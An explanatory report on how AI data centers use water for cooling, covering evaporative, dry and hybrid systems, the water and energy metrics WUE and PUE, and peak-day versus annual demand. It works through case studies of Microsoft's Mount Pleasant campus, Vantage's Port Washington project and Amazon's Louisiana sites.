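# Does water limit the building of AI data centers?

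## How data centers use water, and how the water is counted

A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The newest ones mostly train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they are so big that people describe them by their electricity demand, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

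Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed as fast as the chips produce it. Many data centers do this by evaporating water, which is efficient, and they usually use drinking water from the local utility. As a result, disputes over water are now common where developers want to build. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reports that US officials have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water since January 2025.

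Masanet combined the extremes of assumptions used in published studies and got a high estimate of US data centers' annual water consumption in 2030, on-site and off-site together, that was about 24 times the low one. Forecasts of electricity demand account for a factor of two. The rest comes from different assumptions about how the buildings will be cooled and different ways of counting the water used on-site and at the power plants that supply them.

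### From the chip to the outside air

Heat leaves a data center in two stages. It first moves from the chips into a fluid that circulates inside the building, and then from the building into the outside air. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the demands that data centers place on US public water systems, also uses this division. Masanet instead describes three loops of fluid, which is more useful to engineers but gives nearly the same account of where the water goes.

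According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) uses more than 100 kilowatts in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove the heat from an AI rack fast enough, so pumps push a liquid coolant, often treated water or a mixture of water and glycol, through metal plates that sit on the chips. The warmed coolant then passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to the building's own water loop, and returns to the chips.

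Most data centers still cool their racks with air. Fans blow the air through the racks and then, typically, across coils of chilled water. *Strategic design for water-conscious data centres* (2025), by the engineering firm Arup, puts the share of data centers with liquid cooling at 22%. Even in a liquid-cooled AI rack, air removes about 20% or more of the heat, according to Han and colleagues.

None of this consumes much water. Operators fill the liquid loops once and flush them occasionally. For a data center with 100 MW of computing equipment, Masanet puts the first fill of the chilled-water loop at 0.47 to 1.5 million liters (about 120,000 to 400,000 gallons), or what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. A cooling tower that serves the same 100 MW can evaporate that much in three to ten hours. Humidifiers, which keep static electricity from building up in dry halls, use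 a little more. The exception is an air-cooled design that evaporates water from mist or wet pads into outside air and sends that air straight to the racks.

For everything else, on-site water use depends on the equipment outside. There are three broad options.

- Evaporative cooling usually means a cooling tower. Warm water enters at the top and falls as spray while fans pull outside air up through it. A small part of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. The rest collects at the bottom, cooler, and goes around again.
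- Dry cooling works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air across coils that hold the warm fluid, and nothing evaporates.
- Hybrid cooling is dry cooling with help from evaporation on the hottest days, when a spray or a wet pad cools the air before it reaches the coils.

Any of these may come after a chiller, a refrigeration machine that uses electricity to move heat from a cool loop into a hotter one.

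Evaporating water can cool a data center's coolant further than outside air alone can. A dry cooler can bring its fluid down to a few degrees above the dry-bulb temperature, which is what an ordinary thermometer shows. A cooling tower can get to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach by evaporating water into it. The two temperatures are close in humid air, but the wet-bulb temperature may be 20 °C lower on a desert afternoon. As a result, a cooling tower can often work without a chiller when the outside air is too warm for a dry cooler alone to get the coolant as cold as the chips need.

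How often this happens depends on how warm the chips' coolant can be. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled racks in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With coolant entering the rack at 33 °C, evaporative cooling needed no chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. Dry cooling needed coolant at 49 °C to do the same. (Abu Dhabi, the one exception, needed coolant a degree warmer in both cases.) At 45 °C, dry cooling met that standard on 77% of the world's land area, and Nvidia has indicated that its Rubin generation of chips may accept water that warm. These are model results for a standard cooling system, so a given building will do somewhat better or worse, but they suggest that a new AI data center can avoid evaporative cooling in most places by using more electricity.

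### "Liquid-cooled" and "closed loop"

Companies often describe a planned AI campus as liquid-cooled, with a closed loop that recirculates the same water. Both terms normally refer to the indoor stage of cooling, where liquid instead of air cools the equipment and stays in its pipes. Even an accurate description may not show how much water the campus will use, because that depends on how the heat leaves the building. The same sealed loop can end at dry coolers that consume no water, or at cooling towers that evaporate a million gallons (3.8 million liters) on a hot day.

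The terms "closed-loop" and "closed-circuit" can mislead even when they refer to the outdoor equipment. In a "closed-circuit" cooling tower, the building's fluid runs through a sealed coil and never meets the air, but a separate supply of water runs over the outside of the coil and evaporates. Masanet warns analysts that "closed-loop" heat rejection "doesn't mean 'zero-water' heat rejection."

A resident or a water utility learns more by asking what kind of cooling equipment will be outside the building, how many days a year it will use water, and how much water it will need on the day it uses the most.

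### Withdrawal, consumption and discharge

Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply, whether or not the site later returns it. Discharge is the part it returns, usually as wastewater to a sewer. Consumption is withdrawal minus discharge, and at a data center most of it evaporates. Masanet also distinguishes the water a utility withdraws from the water that reaches its customer, since pipes leak. Companies rarely make that distinction in their reports, and they usually list the metered water they receive from a utility as withdrawal.

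A data center can withdraw more water than another and still consume less. Some data centers pump seawater through a heat exchanger and return it to the sea, so they withdraw a lot of water but consume almost none. A cooling tower withdraws far less water but consumes most of it.

The consumptive ratio is consumption divided by withdrawal. Han and colleagues put it at about 75% for US data centers and about 12% for public water supply as a whole. The ratio is about 20% for manufacturing, 5 to 15% for city homes and around 10% for offices. Homes and offices consume little of what they withdraw because most of the water that goes down a drain reaches a treatment plant and then a river. A data center that accounts for 1% of the withdrawals from a town's supply therefore accounts for about 6% of the consumption. The share of consumption matters to people who depend on the river downstream, while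 an engineer worried about the size of the treatment plant needs to know the data center's share of withdrawals during a heatwave.

The 75% figure is a sensible central value, but it is not a measured constant. Han and colleagues reviewed the 2024 sustainability reports of 12 large operators, and only five had published enough to calculate the share of withdrawn water that is consumed. Those five range from 72% to 91%. For the other seven, they used 75%, a value from a study of water supply around Washington, DC. One of the seven had reported withdrawing about 1.8 billion gallons (6.8 billion liters) worldwide in the year and discharging half of it, which gives a ratio of 50%. To reconcile this with the 75% default, Han and colleagues assigned more than a third of the operator's water to offices, an assumption that may well be right.

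### WUE and PUE

Operators mostly publish two ratios. WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the liters of water a data center consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses, normally averaged over a year. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling, power conversion and lighting add 10% to the electricity the computers use.

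With these, the annual water consumption behind a data center comes to:

on-site consumption = computing electricity × WUE

off-site consumption = computing electricity × PUE × liters consumed per kilowatt-hour generated

The second line covers indirect water use at power plants but leaves out the water used to make chips. It includes PUE because a building that needs more electricity needs more generation. A cooling design that saves water on site can therefore move some of the consumption to the power plant, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) explains.

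The definition of WUE is less settled than that of most engineering ratios. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced it in 2011 as "annual water usage" per kilowatt-hour and included water that a cooling tower drains to the sewer, which makes it a measure of withdrawal. The international standard that followed, ISO/IEC 30134-9, has a general formula that subtracts the water leaving the site, but it also has three measurement categories that count water differently. Category 1 counts all the water the site takes in. Category 2 subtracts water that goes on to non-industrial reuse. Category 3 makes further subtractions for reuse and rainwater, and adds water used to generate the electricity. For a tower that drains a quarter of its intake, counting withdrawal instead of consumption raises WUE by a third. Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data center water use and found none that stated which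 category its WUE figures belonged to. PUE has a similar but smaller problem, because the result depends on whether the operator meters the computers' electricity at the machines or further upstream.

The table gives the figures that Han and colleagues derived for the 12 operators' US data centers in 2024. They do not name the companies. "Hyperscale" operators are technology companies that run their own very large data centers, and "colocation" operators rent out space, power and cooling to others. The WUE figures are annual and count water consumed on site.

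| Operator | WUE (L/kWh) | PUE | Consumptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 (assumed) | 75% (assumed) |
| Colocation-5 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 75% (assumed) |
| Hyperscale-1 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 78% |
| Colocation-2 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 77% |
| Colocation-3 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 91% |
| Colocation-6 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 75% (assumed) |
| Colocation-1 | 0.62 | 1.25 (assumed) | 75% (assumed) |
| Hyperscale-2 | 0.38 | 1.16 | 75% (assumed) |
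| Colocation-4 | 0.29 | 1.46 | 78% |
| Hyperscale-3 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 72% |
| Hyperscale-5 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 75% (assumed) |
| Colocation-7 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 75% (assumed) |

Even without the lowest figure, the range is more than tenfold, from about 0.1 to 1.4 L/kWh. At a steady computing load of 100 MW, each 1 L/kWh equals 2.4 million liters a day, or 0.63 million gallons per day (MGD). At each fleet's average rate, a load of that size would consume about 0.86 MGD (3.3 million liters per day) on site at Hyperscale-4 and about 0.06 MGD (0.24 million liters per day) at Hyperscale-5.

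Some of these entries relied heavily on guesswork. Several companies report only worldwide totals, so Han and colleagues had to guess what share of the business is American. Errors in that guess mostly cancel out of WUE, because it scales water and electricity alike, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the volumes. Errors in converting withdrawal to consumption do affect WUE. For example, Hyperscale-5 publishes a withdrawal-based WUE of 0.13 L/kWh, which Han and colleagues multiplied by an assumed 75% to get 0.10.

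The averages, weighted by computing electricity, are 0.55 L/kWh for the hyperscale operators and 0.65 L/kWh for the colocation operators. Both are well below the 1.8 L/kWh that Arup gives as today's average. Arup cites that figure in connection with an industry pact that aims for 0.4 L/kWh in water-stressed locations by 2040. Masanet found studies that assumed a US average for 2030 between 0.22 and 2.5 L/kWh. The highest figure is based on mostly air-cooled racks with evaporative cooling outside, and every company in the table is well below it.

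A fleet average also combines sites that use evaporative cooling with sites that don't. Han and colleagues note that one large colocation company reported a WUE of 1.55 L/kWh for 2024 at its evaporatively cooled sites alone. For 2025, Equinix, a colocation company, reports a WUE of 0.91 L/kWh worldwide and 1.41 L/kWh at the sites that use evaporative cooling.

### A worked example: 100 MW

The evaporative sites cluster around 1.5 because of the physics of evaporation. Suppose a data center produces 100 MW of heat day and night, and all of it leaves by evaporation.

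1. The heat that water absorbs as it evaporates depends slightly on temperature. Zhang and colleagues use 2,501 − 2.361 × T kilojoules per kilogram, with T in degrees Celsius. At 30 °C that is 2,430 kilojoules, or 2.43 megajoules, for each kilogram, which is about a liter.
2. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates 3.6 / 2.43 = 1.48 liters.
3. Over a day, 100 MW comes to 2.4 million kilowatt-hours. Carrying that away evaporates 3.56 million liters, or 0.94 MGD. This is on-site consumption.

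The site has to withdraw more water than it evaporates. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *WaterSense at Work Section 6.3 Cooling Towers* (2023) lists four ways for water to leave a tower: evaporation, blowdown, drift, and leaks or overflows. Drift is droplets that the fans blow out, roughly 1% of the evaporation or less in a well-built tower. Blowdown, which matters much more, is water that operators drain and replace with fresh water to limit the buildup of minerals. Evaporation leaves these minerals behind, so without blowdown the remaining water would get steadily saltier until it coated the equipment with scale.

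How salty they let it get is the number of cycles of concentration, C. The US Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* defines it as the concentration of dissolved solids in the blowdown divided by the concentration in the fresh water. At four cycles, the drained water is four times as salty as the supply. The minerals that enter have to equal the minerals that leave, so blowdown must be 1/C of the withdrawal. Ignoring drift and leaks, evaporation is the rest, and therefore:

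withdrawal = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

consumptive ratio = (C − 1) / C

With C = 4, the site withdraws 1.25 MGD (4.7 million liters per day), drains 0.31 MGD (1.2 million liters per day) and has a consumptive ratio of 75%. With C = 9, the value that Zhang and colleagues use, it withdraws 1.06 MGD (4.0 million liters per day) and the ratio rises to 89%. The tower evaporates the same amount in both cases but takes less from the utility in the second, so a higher consumptive ratio does not always mean that a site uses more water.

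The formula can also help check the five ratios that can be calculated from companies' own figures. The lowest, 72%, corresponds to about 3.6 cycles and the highest, 91%, to about 11. Both are plausible for a cooling tower, which makes the 75% default somewhat more credible.

### Why real towers differ

Most towers evaporate more or less water than the one in the example. In cool weather, the air passing through a tower carries off some of the heat by warming up, so less water evaporates. In hot, dry weather, the incoming air can cool down as it picks up moisture, so evaporation has to absorb heat from the air as well as from the computers. Chillers also add heat. A chiller that uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity to move 5 kilowatt-hours of heat sends 6 kilowatt-hours of heat to the tower, which raises consumption in the example from 0.94 MGD to 1.13 MGD (4.3 million liters per day).

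In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, these effects made annual WUE range from 0.38 to 2.63 L/kWh, depending on climate and coolant temperature, with a median of 1.21. Their WUE includes blowdown, so it should be compared with the example's withdrawal at nine cycles, 1.67 L/kWh. The median tower therefore withdraws about a quarter less water than the simple calculation suggests, and the worst case withdraws over 50% more.

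Operators can also save water by turning off the spray in cooler weather. The simulated towers sprayed water whenever the outside air was above freezing, which Zhang and colleagues call a common but conservative practice. When the spray started only at 10 °C, median water use fell to 0.82 L/kWh. Starting at 20 °C lowered it to 0.37 L/kWh, and starting at 30 °C lowered it to 0.03 L/kWh. This choice made more difference than any other in the model. Operators can change the starting temperature in the control settings, provided that the equipment can handle the cooling load without water on days below that temperature.

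A utility has to plan for the peak day, and published estimates of peak-day demand vary even more widely. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 MW of computing equipment generally requires 0.5 to 2.5 MGD (1.9 to 9.5 million liters per day) of peak-day withdrawal capacity. The low and high ends of that range have quite different bases. The worked example's 1.25 MGD falls well within the range.

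The high end, for cooling towers, is an annual WUE of 1.2 L/kWh multiplied by 2.5, to go from an average day to a peak day with some planning margin, and then divided by the 75% consumptive ratio. The figure before that division implies that the site evaporates 3.0 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing on its peak day, twice the amount needed to remove the computers' heat. Chillers running at full power in desert air could explain much of the difference, but in a milder climate a good part of it must be safety margin.

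Han and colleagues add that hot climates might push the requirement above 5 MGD (19 million liters per day), and they point to data centers in Arizona with monthly WUE figures above 9 L/kWh, six times the evaporation in the example. Removing heat seems unlikely to take that much water. A metering problem, or water used for something other than cooling, seems more likely.

The low-end estimate starts with hybrid cooling, which needs about 1 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) for each 100 MW, according to company data. It then halves that figure because warmer coolant lets dry coolers do more of the cooling. The halving is a judgment rather than a measurement. A data center with dry cooling alone would need almost no water capacity.

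### Annual use and peak-day use

Water utilities build for the day of highest demand. A utility's water capacity is the most it can treat and deliver in a day, and it has already promised part of this to existing customers. Whether it can serve a new data center depends on how much is left at the height of summer, when other customers are watering their lawns. The peaking factor, which is use on the highest day divided by use on the average day, relates a data center's peak demand to the water use in a company's annual report. Han and colleagues estimate a peaking factor of 3 to 10 for data centers, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for a utility's other users combined.

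Hybrid cooling pushes the factor up. It typically needs water for only 5 to 15% of the year, Han and colleagues write, and those days are the hottest ones. To see what follows, take the 100 MW site from the example, at four cycles of concentration, and run it in two ways. In one it evaporates water every day. In the other it stays dry except on the hottest 10% of days, when it evaporates just as much as before. (A real hybrid system would probably shed only part of its heat by evaporation on those days, which lowers the peak.)

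| On-site water, 100 MW of heat | Evaporates all year | Evaporates on the hottest 10% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Annual withdrawal | 457 million gallons (1.73 billion liters) | 46 million gallons (173 million liters) |
| Average-day withdrawal | 1.25 MGD (4.7 million liters per day) | 0.125 MGD (0.47 million liters per day) |
| Peak-day withdrawal | 1.25 MGD (4.7 million liters per day) | 1.25 MGD (4.7 million liters per day) |
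| Annual WUE (consumption) | 1.48 L/kWh | 0.15 L/kWh |
| Peaking factor | 1 | 10 |

The hybrid site cuts annual withdrawal and consumption by 90%, which is a real gain for a river or an aquifer. Its WUE would put it near the bottom of the company table, with the operators that use the least water per kilowatt-hour. But the utility needs the same pumps, pipes and treatment plant for either version, and it sells the hybrid only a tenth as much water to pay for them.

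A storage tank on the site can even out demand over a hot afternoon, but supplying water at this rate through a two-week heatwave would take 17.5 million gallons (66 million liters) of stored water.

Comparisons with households are misleading in the same way. By Masanet's figure, the average American home takes in 138 gallons (522 liters) a day for indoor use. Averaged over a year, the hybrid site withdraws the same amount of water as about 900 such homes, but on a peak day it withdraws the same amount as 9,000.

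## Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin: a closed-loop AI data center

Fairwater is Microsoft's AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village beside the city of Racine and close to Lake Michigan. It stands on land once meant for a screen factory that Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, never built at the promised scale. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, says it contains hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives its capacity as 337.6 MW, though Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI supercomputers, identifies it as a 450 MW project. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that the $3.3 billion building was fully operational, according to W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026).

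A second data center is already under construction there, and 15 more are planned, according to a fact check for the news site Wisconsin Watch (Kertscher, 2026).

### What is sealed and what evaporates

More than 90% of the servers use closed-loop liquid cooling, according to display boards Microsoft (2026) prepared for a public open house in June. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that hot water from the AI halls flows to banks of cooling fins on either side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 meters) in size, blow outside air across the fins. The cooled water then flows back inside. By the definitions used here, this is dry cooling.

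Accounts differ on the chillers. Tom's Hardware reports Microsoft's claim that Fairwater has the second-largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world, while Axios' *Microsoft points to lower water use in AI era* (2026) describes air-cooled chillers outside the company's newest AI buildings. Lockwood mentions only dry coolers. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a "water-cooled" chiller passes its heat to a loop of water, which can then release it through either a dry cooler or a cooling tower. Whichever account is right, cooling the AI servers evaporates no water. The difference matters for electricity use, because chillers use far more than fans.

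The remaining servers, fewer than 10%, are conventional machines cooled by outside air. When that air is warmer than 85°F (29.4°C), the building cools it by wetting it before it reaches the servers. Microsoft expects to do this for less than 5% of the year. According to the company's fact sheet (2025), the water circulates two to five times. Part of it evaporates, and the rest normally goes to the local wastewater plant.

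At Fairwater, evaporation cools the conventional servers, which are separate from the air-cooled parts of the liquid-cooled racks. The heat that air removes from those racks presumably passes through coils into the sealed water system and leaves through the dry coolers with the rest of their heat.

### A peak thirty times the average

Han and colleagues describe an unnamed AI data center in Wisconsin that has requested capacity for 0.7 million gallons (2.7 million liters) of water a day to cool its non-AI servers. It would withdraw only about 23,000 gallons (87,000 liters) a day on average, and would need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year.

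The site is Mount Pleasant. Han and colleagues cite a Wisconsin Public Radio (WPR) story, and their numbers match those in WPR's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025). WPR got the numbers from the city of Racine, whose utility supplies the campus. An environmental group had requested the records and waited 210 days before its lawyers sued. The city released them two days later, and its press release (City of Racine, 2025) confirms that they concern water use at Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data center.

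The table shows Racine's projections, along with the average and peaking factor calculated from them. WPR calls the wastewater figures only "daily", but they must be for the peak day, because a year at that rate would far exceed the annual totals.

| On-site water, projected | First phase | With later phases |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-day withdrawal | 234,000 gallons (886,000 liters) | 702,000 gallons (2.66 million liters) |
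| Annual withdrawal | 2.8 million gallons (10.6 million liters) | 8.4 million gallons (31.8 million liters) |
| Average-day withdrawal | 7,700 gallons (29,000 liters) | 23,000 gallons (87,000 liters) |
| Peak-day discharge | 81,000 gallons (307,000 liters) | 243,000 gallons (920,000 liters) |
| Annual discharge | 2 million gallons (7.6 million liters) | 6 million gallons (22.7 million liters) |
| Peaking factor (withdrawal) | about 30 | about 30 |

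The annual figure is only 2.8 million gallons because water use on nearly every day of the year is far below the peak of 234,000 gallons. One reader of the WPR story multiplied the peak-day figure by 365, got 85 million gallons, and asked in the comments, "What am I missing?"

The projections also allow a rough estimate of how much water goes to cooling and how much to people. The full campus would consume about 65% of the water it withdraws on the peak day, but only about 29% over the whole year (2.4 million of 8.4 million gallons). This is probably because most of the annual water goes to sinks and toilets, and nearly all of that returns to the sewer. If cooling always consumes about two thirds of its water, as it does on the peak day, it accounts for about 3.7 million gallons (14 million liters) of the annual withdrawal. People use the other 4.7 million gallons (18 million liters), or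 about 13,000 gallons (49,000 liters) a day, which is plausible for the 800 to 2,000 workers in Microsoft's forecasts. The split is approximate because it depends on the rounded discharge figure.

On this estimate, a year's cooling water equals about five days at the peak rate. The system would evaporate water for 480 hours a year, or 20 full days, so it would usually run far below its maximum even when it was on. Those 480 hours are 5.5% of the year, slightly more than the "less than 5%" in Microsoft's leaflets. The peaking factor reaches 30 because the cold climate makes evaporation rare.

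An older Microsoft campus in West Des Moines, Iowa, is a useful comparison because the local utility publishes the campus's monthly water use. From those figures, Han and colleagues estimate a daily peaking factor of at least 6.5. In 2022 the utility announced that it would consider more data centers only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage". Microsoft unveiled its zero-water design two years later. Such pressure may well have contributed to the design, although the company also had other reasons to save water.

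In December 2024 a Microsoft manager gave WPR a different peak figure for Mount Pleasant, 350,000 gallons (1.3 million liters) a day. In May 2026 a state official put the peak at 468,000 gallons (1.8 million liters) and the average at 15,000 (57,000 liters), according to WPR's *Microsoft Doesn’t Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact* (2026). The official's numbers are almost exactly twice those for the first phase, and Racine's larger numbers are three times those for the first phase, so the two forecasts probably count different numbers of phases. Probably neither covers 15 further data centers.

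### What would have happened with cooling towers

Racine can spare the water Microsoft expects to use. The city has permission to divert up to 7 MGD (26 million liters per day) of Lake Michigan water to the area, and Microsoft's projected peak withdrawal is a tenth of that. Racine obtained the permission in 2018 for Foxconn, under an exception to the Great Lakes Compact, the agreement that bans most transfers of water out of the lakes' basin.

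At the rate in the earlier 100 MW example, cooling towers for the first phase's 337.6 MW of heat would have withdrawn about 4.2 MGD (16 million liters per day), or 60% of the diversion. Three phases of that size would have needed nearly 13 MGD (48 million liters per day). Towers in Wisconsin would use less than this on most days, but three phases would have reached the limit in summer. With dry cooling for the AI servers, Microsoft can keep building without asking for more lake water.

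Politics threatened the project more than water supply did. At one point Racine wanted to renegotiate its agreement with Mount Pleasant, and WPR's *Racine wants to renegotiate agreement that will bring Microsoft center* described the dispute over water as a threat to the whole project. The data center opened anyway. In 2026, Jonathan Noble, one of Microsoft's directors of government affairs, was asked whether water affects where the company builds. He said it had grown in the Great Lakes region because of customer demand, ready industrial sites and access to power. Noble was defending the company's record to an audience that protects the lakes, but the projections fit his account, since a campus that withdraws this little water could be built in many places.

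### How true is "zero water"?

Nadella says the closed loop that cools the GPUs needs "zero water for operations after construction", which is nearly true. Microsoft expects to replace the water in the loop about every six years (The Daily Reporter, 2026). Scaling Masanet's estimate of the first fill up to Fairwater's capacity gives 0.4 to 1.3 million gallons (1.6 to 5.1 million liters). Replacing that much water every six years averages at most 8% of the first phase's small annual withdrawal.

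The claim does not hold for the whole campus, which evaporates water on hot days and supplies water to several hundred workers. In its fact sheets, Microsoft promises only "mostly zero-water" cooling. Annual water use is still very low. If the first phase ran at 337.6 MW of computing all year, its WUE would be about 0.001 L/kWh, compared with 0.06 L/kWh for the lowest company average in the earlier table.

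The weakest claim is on an open-house board, where Microsoft compares the first data center's annual water use to that of a typical restaurant. The comparison may be fair for the year as a whole, but on the hottest day the building could withdraw as much water as 30 such restaurants. The board would have been more helpful if it had also included the peak-day figure.

Fairwater is not typical of the company either. Microsoft's internal forecasts from 2025 showed annual water needs at about 100 data center complexes more than tripling this decade, to 28 billion liters (7.4 billion gallons), presumably counted as withdrawal. The New York Times investigation that obtained the forecasts, published in the Star as *Microsoft pledged to save water in the AI era* (2026), calls the size of the increase a moving target. Older buildings keep their existing cooling, so a zero-water design for new AI halls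 does not change their water use. Outsiders may soon find this easier to check, because the company now publishes water use for each campus, as Miller (2026) reports in *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage*.

A data center that evaporates no water may still need a large water capacity. In Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, the developer Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle that it expects to use about 22,000 gallons (83,000 liters) of water on its peak day. Yet Han and colleagues found that Vantage had asked for 1.2 MGD (4.5 million liters per day) of capacity, in a town with less than 2 MGD (7.6 million liters per day) to spare. According to early reports, this capacity was for cooling, but Vantage has since told the state that it is for fighting fires. The request reportedly led to more than $100 million of water infrastructure work, which the developer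 is paying for.

### What dry cooling costs in electricity

Microsoft pays for the water it saves with electricity, and it pays the most on hot afternoons.

A chiller needs more electricity the further it has to raise the temperature of the heat it moves. Suppose that it has to keep a water loop at 20°C, and that it can only shed heat at 10°C above the temperature of the outside air. On a 25°C day it has to raise the heat by 15 degrees. On a 40°C afternoon it has to raise it by 30. For an ideal machine, the electricity needed per unit of heat is this difference divided by the loop's absolute temperature, which is 293 kelvin:

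- mild day: 15 / 293 = 5%
- hot afternoon: 30 / 293 = 10%

Real chillers use considerably more energy than an ideal chiller, but their energy use rises in much the same way. Evaporation helps because the chiller then works against the wet-bulb temperature instead of the ordinary air temperature. In a desert, the wet-bulb temperature is low enough that the chiller needs little energy.

Dry coolers without chillers also need more power in hot weather. As the air gets closer to the temperature of the coolant, each cubic meter removes less heat, so the fans have to move more air. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so a fan that spins 25% faster needs about twice the power. The data center's demand therefore peaks when air conditioners are also raising demand across the region.

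The best figure for the extra energy needed to cool without evaporation over a year comes from Google's sustainability data, as reported by Han and colleagues. A Google data center in Nevada that mostly avoids evaporation had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than a Google site that relies heavily on it. If the evaporative site had a PUE of 1.09, which is typical of the best operators, the other would be at 1.16 to 1.20. For 100 MW of computing, the difference is 7 to 11 MW, averaged over the year. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the two sites can also differ in age, equipment and weather. The extra energy use at Fairwater is probably smaller, because Wisconsin is much cooler than Nevada.

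Karimi and colleagues collected monthly figures for 2019 from two data centers in Phoenix, one with 54 MW of computing capacity and dry coolers, the other with 34.5 MW and cooling towers. Han and colleagues reproduce the data and take them as further evidence that evaporation saves energy. The saving is consistent with physics, but its exact size is less reliable because the same study is the source of the monthly WUE figures above 9 L/kWh, which seem too high for cooling alone. The Phoenix data do show that a large data center can run on dry coolers in one of the hottest cities in the United States, and could do so before liquid-cooled AI racks were common.

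An annual average also hides the extra power demand at the summer peak, which is what worries grid operators. For 100 MW of computing, Han and colleagues assume that evaporation lowers PUE by 0.15 at the peak, saving 15 MW. They double this to 30 MW because data centers commonly reserve twice the power they use. Building generators for 30 MW would cost $37 million in the South and $71 million in the Northeast. Avoiding the need for those generators would take enough water capacity for peak-day withdrawals of 0.5 to 2.5 MGD (1.9 to 9.5 million liters per day), which would cost $12.5 to 62.5 million.

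The paper concludes, correctly, that water is an economically competitive way to reduce peak demand, but a lot depends on the doubling. Without it, the generators cost $19 million to $35 million, and the midpoint of the range for water is $37.5 million. The two options then cost about the same, and the choice depends on whether the local grid or the local waterworks has spare capacity.

### Amazon's choice in Louisiana

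Amazon, by contrast, will use evaporative cooling on hot days at its first data center campuses in Louisiana, where it is investing $12 billion. (Han and colleagues don't name Amazon in their text, but they cite its announcement.) Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for public water infrastructure and says it will use only "verified surplus water".

The pledge is about 3% of the investment. Han and colleagues use a cost of $10 to 40 million per MGD for new capacity. At that rate, $400 million would buy 10 to 40 MGD (38 to 150 million liters per day), much more than most single campuses request. Amazon has not disclosed how much capacity it will get, and some of the money may go to repairs or improvements for other customers.

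In return, Amazon claims, evaporation "reduces electricity demand by 25–35%" when the grid is at its summer peak. It is unclear whether this means the demand of the whole data center or only of its coolers. Han and colleagues apply the range to whole data centers in one passage and to the coolers alone in another, where they widen it to 10 to 35%.

The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes 60 to 80% of a data center's non-computing power to cooling in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*. Even at 80%, cooling would make up 25% of a site's total electricity only if all non-computing uses together made up 31%, which means a PUE of 1.45. For cooling to make up 35%, the PUE would have to be about 1.8. Evaporation would save that much only if it eliminated cooling power altogether, which it can't, because the pumps and fans keep running. A new, well-designed campus should have a PUE below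 1.45 even on a hot afternoon. Louisiana is also humid, so evaporation has less of an advantage there than it would in Arizona.

Amazon's percentage therefore almost certainly refers to cooling power. Suppose a dry-cooled site with 100 MW of computing has a PUE of 1.35 on the hottest day, and 28 MW of the extra 35 MW goes to cooling. Cutting cooling power by 25 to 35% would save 7 to 10 MW, or 5 to 7% of the site's total demand, which is broadly in line with Google's gap in Nevada. If the percentage referred to the whole site, the saving would be 34 to 47 MW, more than the 28 MW used for cooling.

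A saving of 5 to 7% at the peak is still worthwhile. For a gigawatt of computing, it comes to 70 to 100 MW when power is scarcest. Amazon's choice is reasonable where a town has surplus water and the grid is short of power, but "25–35%" makes the saving sound about five times larger than it is.

### Warmer coolant

Chips that can take warmer coolant reduce this trade-off. Han and colleagues give 29°C as a typical water temperature for air-cooled servers and around 40°C for liquid-cooled ones. If dry coolers can bring the water to within four degrees of the air temperature, they can serve air-cooled servers without chillers until the air reaches about 25°C, and liquid-cooled servers until about 36°C. In Wisconsin, the air often gets warmer than 25°C in summer but hardly ever reaches 36°C.

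Because the chillers stay off in a liquid-cooled hall, the operator saves electricity and has little reason to evaporate water. Evaporation still reduces the electricity the fans use on a hot day, but it saves much less than it would in a hall that needs chillers.

Nvidia has indicated that its Rubin chips may accept water at 45°C, which would raise the limit to about 41°C. That tolerance does not guarantee that every building with Rubin chips can do without chillers. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, water that warm made dry cooling sufficient on most of the world's land, but not in every climate.

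The equipment that stays air-cooled is the other limitation. If air removes 20% of the heat from an AI rack, then 20 MW of every 100 MW of heat still needs the cooler water. On a hot afternoon, chillers that move 5 kilowatt-hours of heat with 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity would use 4 MW for this part, compared with 20 MW if all the heat had to pass through them. If the operator used cooling towers instead, they would withdraw about 0.25 MGD (0.95 million liters per day) at the peak, compared with 1.25 MGD (4.7 million liters per day) if they handled all the heat.

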